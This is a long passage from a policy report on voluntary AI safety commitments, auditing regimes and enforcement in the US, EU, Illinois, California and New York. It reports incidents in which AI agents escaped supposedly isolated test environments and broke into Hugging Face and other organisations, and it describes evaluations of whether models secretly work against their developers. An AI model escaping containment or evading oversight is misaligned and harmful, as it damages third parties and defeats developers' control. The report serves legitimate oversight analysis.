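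2. Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing.
4. Give an independent committee of the board responsibility for overseeing all this.

The four layers resemble the division of responsibility in Commitment 8 of the EU code, but under the accord reports go to the company's own board committee, while in Europe the AI Office also receives the evidence. The signatories will meet to agree standards among themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor.

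The original text had no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
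| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those safeguards into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

Oddly, companies must hire the auditor a month before they need to have the minimum standards it would presumably check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the board meeting is only an aim.

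If a signatory has hired nobody by 1 January, the accord provides no fine and no procedure for expelling it. Any legal consequence would have to come from another law. Trump has called the pledge "morally binding", and he could criticise the company in public, which may matter to a firm that wants federal contracts or fears new restrictions.

### Whether companies have kept such promises

The most direct test of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

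A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. It may still have done so, since companies have good reason to keep security details quiet. Some signatories mainly sell products built on AI, so promises written for frontier developers fit them badly. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders cannot verify the promises than that companies broke them.

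The simplest measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a framework. Twenty companies signed the commitments, and at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not specify a capability level at which the company would pause development, although specifying one is close to the central promise made in Seoul. The criteria are stricter than the commitments, however, so a low score does not by itself show that a company broke its promise.

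A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to establish a breach. Google released the model in March 2025 and published a detailed safety report only weeks later. About 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was honouring its public promises, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and a survey. The grades cover safety practices in general, not just the 2023 and Seoul promises. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth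 to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers judged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Score sheets can miss such changes if they only check whether companies keep their current commitments.

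The grades need careful interpretation because poor practice is difficult to separate from poor disclosure. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and three of those four got an F. Mistral objected that the method does not suit companies that publish their models' weights. The institute also campaigns for binding rules, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the June executive order but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

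Companies seem to keep specific, visible promises, such as publishing a framework or giving government testers access, more often than demanding ones. The evidence is weakest on the most important promises, because outsiders cannot see whether a company has secured its model weights or would really stop work on a model when it has promised to.

### How a promise acquires force

When a government agency buys a model, it can make the supplier's testing or security commitments a term of the contract and cancel if the supplier breaks them. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" directed agencies to require political neutrality in their contracts for language models.

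Governments can also use their buying power against a company's safety promises. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian".

Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as deception. It could treat a broken safety pledge the same way, but the pledge would have to be specific enough to be false and important enough to affect customers' choices. "We have hired an independent auditor" would qualify more easily than "we have robust internal controls". Listed companies that mislead investors also risk being sued by them.

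State law offers a more direct way to enforce the commitment. If a signatory describes its accord auditor in the safety framework that California requires, then dismisses the auditor without changing the framework, the state's attorney general can sue. Federal officials could not sue under the accord itself.

Export controls are the most forceful example so far. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It disabled both models for all customers.

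The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reconsider if the company did not keep these commitments. Anthropic has strong reasons to honour them, even though they look voluntary, because it had just lost access to its own products for more than two weeks.

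The episode probably influenced other developers. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Such pressure works faster than a statute, but it comes without published criteria or a hearing, and the government can apply it to one company and not its rivals.

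Legislators can also make a voluntary practice compulsory, as California did with safety frameworks. The accord's signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps". The law firm Skadden thinks the June order's voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

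### When a promise takes the place of law

Voluntary agreements have advantages over state laws. The accord's signatories set their first deadlines about nine weeks after signing, while Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. Testing agreements also give officials access to the model itself, which no American state law does.

The danger is that a government treats the promise as a reason to repeal existing laws or pass no new ones. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a later White House proposal that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Neither an executive order nor the accord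 can repeal a state statute. But if Congress overrode the state laws and kept federal commitments voluntary, Calder would no longer have to publish a framework, report an incident or answer to an attorney general. The accord, which covers only the companies that signed it, would then be much of what remained.

Japan's ministers have decided to add penalties after some companies refused to answer the government's questions. The United Kingdom has moved more slowly. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and that July the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, mentioned legislation. Ministers then delayed the bill, and by mid-2025 they were considering a broader one that would also cover copyright. As of December 2026, the country has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security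 Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees, and a company that dislikes the findings can withhold its next model.

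## Independent auditors and outside evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute can lose access to a developer's models if the developer dislikes what the institute finds. Private evaluators can lose access in the same way, and some also depend on developers for money or computing power. Lawmakers are relying on them anyway. Illinois will require a yearly audit, the EU code requires outside testing, and signatories of the White House accord must engage an auditor by the end of December.

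### Testing a model, auditing compliance and assessing a company

Model testers find out what a model can do. For GPT-5, OpenAI brought in outside teams to test it on long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. Testers need access to the model, ideally with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible, but they can work without knowing much about the company.

A compliance auditor checks whether a developer did what the law or its own safety framework requires. The auditor needs unredacted documents, test records and access to staff who can explain them, but might never run the model.

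A company-wide assessor checks whether a developer has its risks under control, including those from models it uses only internally. An early example of such an assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

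The hypothetical developer Calder, whose model gave novices a gain of 35 points against a danger threshold of 50, shows how the jobs differ.

| Review | What it could establish about Calder | Access it needs | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Whether the gain is really 35 points | The model, with safeguards reduced | Developer, government or donors |
| Compliance audit | Whether Calder ran the tests its framework promises and acted on the results | Unredacted documents, test records, staff | Developer |
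| Company-wide assessment | Whether a threshold of 50 is defensible, and who chose it | All of the above, plus internal systems and private interviews | Developer or donors |

METR has relied mainly on donations and has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. Few organisations can afford to decline such payment, so in most audits the company under review pays the auditor.

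### The audits that California and New York dropped

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. In July 2025 its successor, SB 53, gained a similar clause, which would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Legislators deleted the clause in September, shortly before the final vote. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill became law. Advocates had pushed for the audits in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

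On outside review, both laws kept only disclosure duties, so a developer that used no outside assessors can comply by saying so.

One common objection is that nobody has agreed what a good AI audit looks like. The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument at a hearing on a later bill to register AI auditors, calling the register premature and warning that it would encourage audits of doubtful quality, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. Supporters compared AI auditors to the accountants who check financial statements, without whom businesses could not work. The lack of agreed standards is a fair reason to phase in an audit duty slowly, but SB 53's audits would not have started for more than four years. It is a weaker reason to have no duty at all, since auditors have little incentive to develop standards for a service that nobody has to buy.

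### The Illinois duty, step by step

Illinois put its audit in Section 10(d) of the act, which the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2026.

1. **Start.** The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Calder qualified in 2027, so it has to start on 1 January.
2. **Choice of auditor.** Calder chooses the auditor, and no state office has to approve it. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Calder may pay a fee but cannot make the payment or its amount depend on the results.
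3. **Competence.** The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm that hires such experts as contractors could therefore qualify.
4. **Access.** The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what Calder has published. Calder may insist that the auditor reads the material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
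5. **Report.** The auditor states whether Calder has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report also assesses Calder's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It names the audit staff, discloses their conflicts of interest and describes the method. The lead auditor signs it.
6. **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, Calder publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

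Calder must retain an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the report. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Under the act's text, the audit covers only Section 10, which deals with the framework, release reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as covering the act's obligations. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor could check whether Calder has the incident procedure its framework describes, but would not have to check whether Calder reported the hospital attack within 72 hours.

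A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but breaking the framework does, so a published account of deviations would give the attorney general something to investigate. Calder may therefore prefer a lenient auditor and a vague framework that is hard to break. The state cannot easily correct for either, because officials receive the same redacted copy as the public.

Illinois can let developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if the federal rules also require independent audits on equivalent or stricter terms.

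### The EU code's outside evaluators

The EU code requires outside testing of models but not a compliance audit. For each systemic risk, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. The independent evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect trade secrets if they will see any. The signatory includes their reports in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators.

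A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, so Calder could skip it for a smaller version of a model it had already assessed. The second is when the developer looked early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't set an amount, so Calder could add either two or ten points to its safety margin.

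After release, signatories must also give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to study the model, and must not sue those who test it in good faith and follow certain rules. Unlike a hired testing firm, these evaluators choose their own questions.

Industry resisted the rule during the drafting. When the third draft came out in March 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, listed burdensome external risk assessments among the draft's serious problems. The Act's preamble gave the companies some support, because it refers to "internal or independent external testing" and so seems to leave developers a choice. The case for the rule is that Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and developers that test only their own work can miss problems they are not looking for.

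The drafters narrowed the rule. The third draft called for outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, but the final code requires only the evaluations. Outsiders therefore measure what Calder's model can do, and Calder itself decides whether the result is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's oversight.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 made closer access for outside evaluators urgent. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They initially had two days on site, and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's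 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access", but the two arrangements turned out differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague. The team works separately from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

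METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

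OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
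- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

The fullest published terms are Apollo's, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of company risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and flagged behaviour |
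| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information freely, outside those categories | OpenAI approves whom Apollo may interview |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
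| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

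The limits on staff contact matter most. An employee can tell an assessor about a test the company quietly stopped running that written records may not mention. The assessor may be unable to prove this from documents, and would then need OpenAI to confirm it under Apollo's terms. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, which is a useful protection, but readers will not learn what the employee said.

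### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports shows how much an evaluator's access affects its results. In May, METR published a review of the section of the February 2026 report that covers the risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) later published a second version of the review and said it expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the update anticipated.

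In November METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found, and said publicly, that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. No American state law yet requires an outside reviewer to publicly correct a developer's account of a serious risk.

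Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions. But readers still have to take METR's word for the estimate instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only as long as METR is more independent than Anthropic.

Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

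### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much the auditor checked and how much it accepted on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can claim | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mostly about particular systems, relying heavily on company information | Best current practice; baseline for all frontier developers |
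| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, while the narrow assignments at OpenAI look closer to AAL-1. Illinois's act does not specify a level, so one auditor could interview thirty people, another could read a folder of documents, and both could certify substantial compliance.

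The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company and choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, for instance when the developer released a new model. The proposal also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

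Many of the 48 contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. They also have the most experience of what developers withhold, and their main demands would constrain auditors as well as developers.

### State-licensed private verifiers

California has moved towards licensing auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The original 2025 version of Senate Bill 813 went further, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have licensed private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

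That presumption was both the attraction for developers and the main danger. Private verifiers could hire specialists at market salaries and revise their methods faster than a ministry could. But they would be selling legal protection, and developers would have a strong incentive to choose the verifier with the easiest test.

Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that show expertise in assessing AI risks. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit will now be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible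 for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

Nine days later Newsom ordered the agency to speed up the scheme. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier laboratories and having them check safety frameworks. This could bring back much of the audit that legislators removed from SB 53. Virginia asked a legislative commission to study independent verifiers by 1 November, according to the policy tracker PRIA. A draft federal bill from Anthropic includes registered evaluators.

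### Enron's auditor and the shortage of evaluators

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Documents released by congressional investigators showed that Enron complained and that Andersen stopped him advising on the account in March 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that created a board to inspect auditors, banned them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and set cooling-off periods. The "auditor of auditors" in *Frontier AI Auditing* copies that board.

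The Illinois act might not have prevented this, because it bans financial interests and payment by results but does not say whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. California's AB 1405 deals with the problem better, because it also bars business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity. Neither state has a rule against clients objecting to a particular auditor. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of its assessors' teams.

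Anthropic also plans to use Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, as an evaluator. Since December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic have had a partnership to sell services built on Claude to large companies. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent. Nobody has shown that the partnership has influenced Faculty's work, but a conflict of interest can look harmless for years, as Andersen's consulting business did until Enron failed.

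A shortage of evaluators makes conflicts like this harder to avoid. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies that signed the accord are looking for auditors at the same time. European rules can exempt a developer from outside testing altogether because of the shortage. Illinois has no such exception, so in 2028 every large developer will have to hire an auditor. If specialist evaluators are still scarce, developers will probably hire large accountancy and consulting firms, many of which also sell AI services.

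## Supervision, investigations and penalties

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own safety framework, but only a public authority can punish the developer. In the European Union, the European Commission requests information, tests models and imposes fines. California and New York each have one office that receives reports and an attorney general who brings cases to court. Japan has no fines yet and South Korea is still in its grace period, so the first cases have come from the European Union and California.

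| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | AI Office, part of the Commission | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who pursues penalties | The Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general; the department for filing failures |
| Power to test a model | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
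| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### How an EU case moves towards a fine

The AI Office prefers to start by talking. European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice, and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the formal powers in order:

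1. **Information request.** The Commission can require documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying.
2. **Evaluation.** If the information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do it.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can tell the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
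4. **Fine.** The Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

A provider also risks a fine for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model. Christoph puts the maximum for refusing information or access at 1% of turnover, but the European Commission's official text of Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for all these breaches.

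The second power is unusually broad. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since 10 August, officials can ask for everything a provider's own employees can use, including the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. They can also make the provider switch off logging so it cannot see which tests they run. That goes further than METR's access at Anthropic.

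When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and many of the most experienced evaluators already work with the companies the Commission supervises.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the breach to act. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

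In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on an initial review of the evidence. Suppose the AI Office believed that Calder, the hypothetical developer with a danger threshold of 50 points, was about to release a model that gave novices serious help with a pathogen. It could block the release before settling any dispute over the threshold.

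Its staff is small for these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times as many, according to Christoph.

Outsiders fill part of the gap. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the Scientific Panel as 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on someone else's model. These people and companies can alert the office to possible problems, but its own staff still have to run any investigation.

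### The first information requests

The Commission first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent AI developers requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives this date. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

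The first of the two groups of recipients consisted of some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

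The second, larger group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Before August, many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none, although the duty to publish one had applied to new models for a year.

The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether companies that refused to sign the code of practice are getting more questions, as the Commission had said they might. Virkkunen said some leading developers received no request because the AI Office had already been in close contact with them, so a request is not evidence of a breach.

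According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Article 101 would allow a fine for ignoring one, but according to Euractiv the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone.

### Whether the Act reaches an unreleased model

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities in a supposedly isolated environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to reach the internet. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports allegations that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days.

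Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic, had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The model got in by simple means, such as guessing weak passwords.

Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover what happens in a developer's tests. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes two passages that support this reading. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The preamble adds that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are released on the market. The definition itself, in Article 3(63), contains a similar exclusion.

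The Commission takes a wider view. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

The lawyers have the stronger argument if the model has never been released. A company puts a model on the market by offering it to customers, and nobody offered these agents to Hugging Face. If an escape were enough to bring a model under the Act, as the official's reading implies, a developer could also acquire duties because of a government tester's mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute had its own escapes in July, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those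 actions.

The Commission has stronger arguments available:

- According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, only one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased. The research exclusion is hard to apply to a model that customers are already using.
- If the unreleased model shared its pre-training run with a released one, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as the same model, already on the market. OpenAI has not said whether it did.
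- Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that come from developing them, not just from selling them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, from unnamed sources, that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The third argument looks the most promising because it concerns how the company manages risk and does not depend on what counts as a release. It still applies only if the Act covers the model.

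OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the attack itself would be retroactive. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. This argument would be weaker if the Commission found that the company's risk assessments were still inadequate in the autumn.

In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how they had changed their risk assessments. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Press reports had called this an "investigation" since October, but as of early December the Commission had not opened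 formal proceedings or imposed fines.

### New York's new office

DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, is part of the New York department that regulates banks and insurers. According to the National Law Review, its online portal is already open and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. They must submit a summary of risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

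The $1,000 daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement also applies to a false one, and can be imposed only after notice and a hearing. The larger penalties require a case brought by the attorney general, who can bring one when a large developer fails to file a required incident report, publishes no framework, breaks its own framework or makes certain misleading statements. Members of the public cannot sue under the RAISE Act.

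New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the law takes effect. The state will therefore start with an office that can write rules and a team to bring cases, which is more than California had. Neither can test models, so both will depend on developers' filings, employees' reports and problems that researchers notice.

### California's first cases

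California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports but cannot fine anyone. Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under SB 53, and a court decides whether to impose them. He has been building up technical staff for enforcement. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February 2026 he was describing a programme for AI oversight and accountability.

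That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

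OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

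Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A court would have to decide what an unclear sentence in a company's document requires, and the company would be the best witness to the intended meaning. Developers are likely to conclude that vague wording is safer. A court could remove that incentive by interpreting ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

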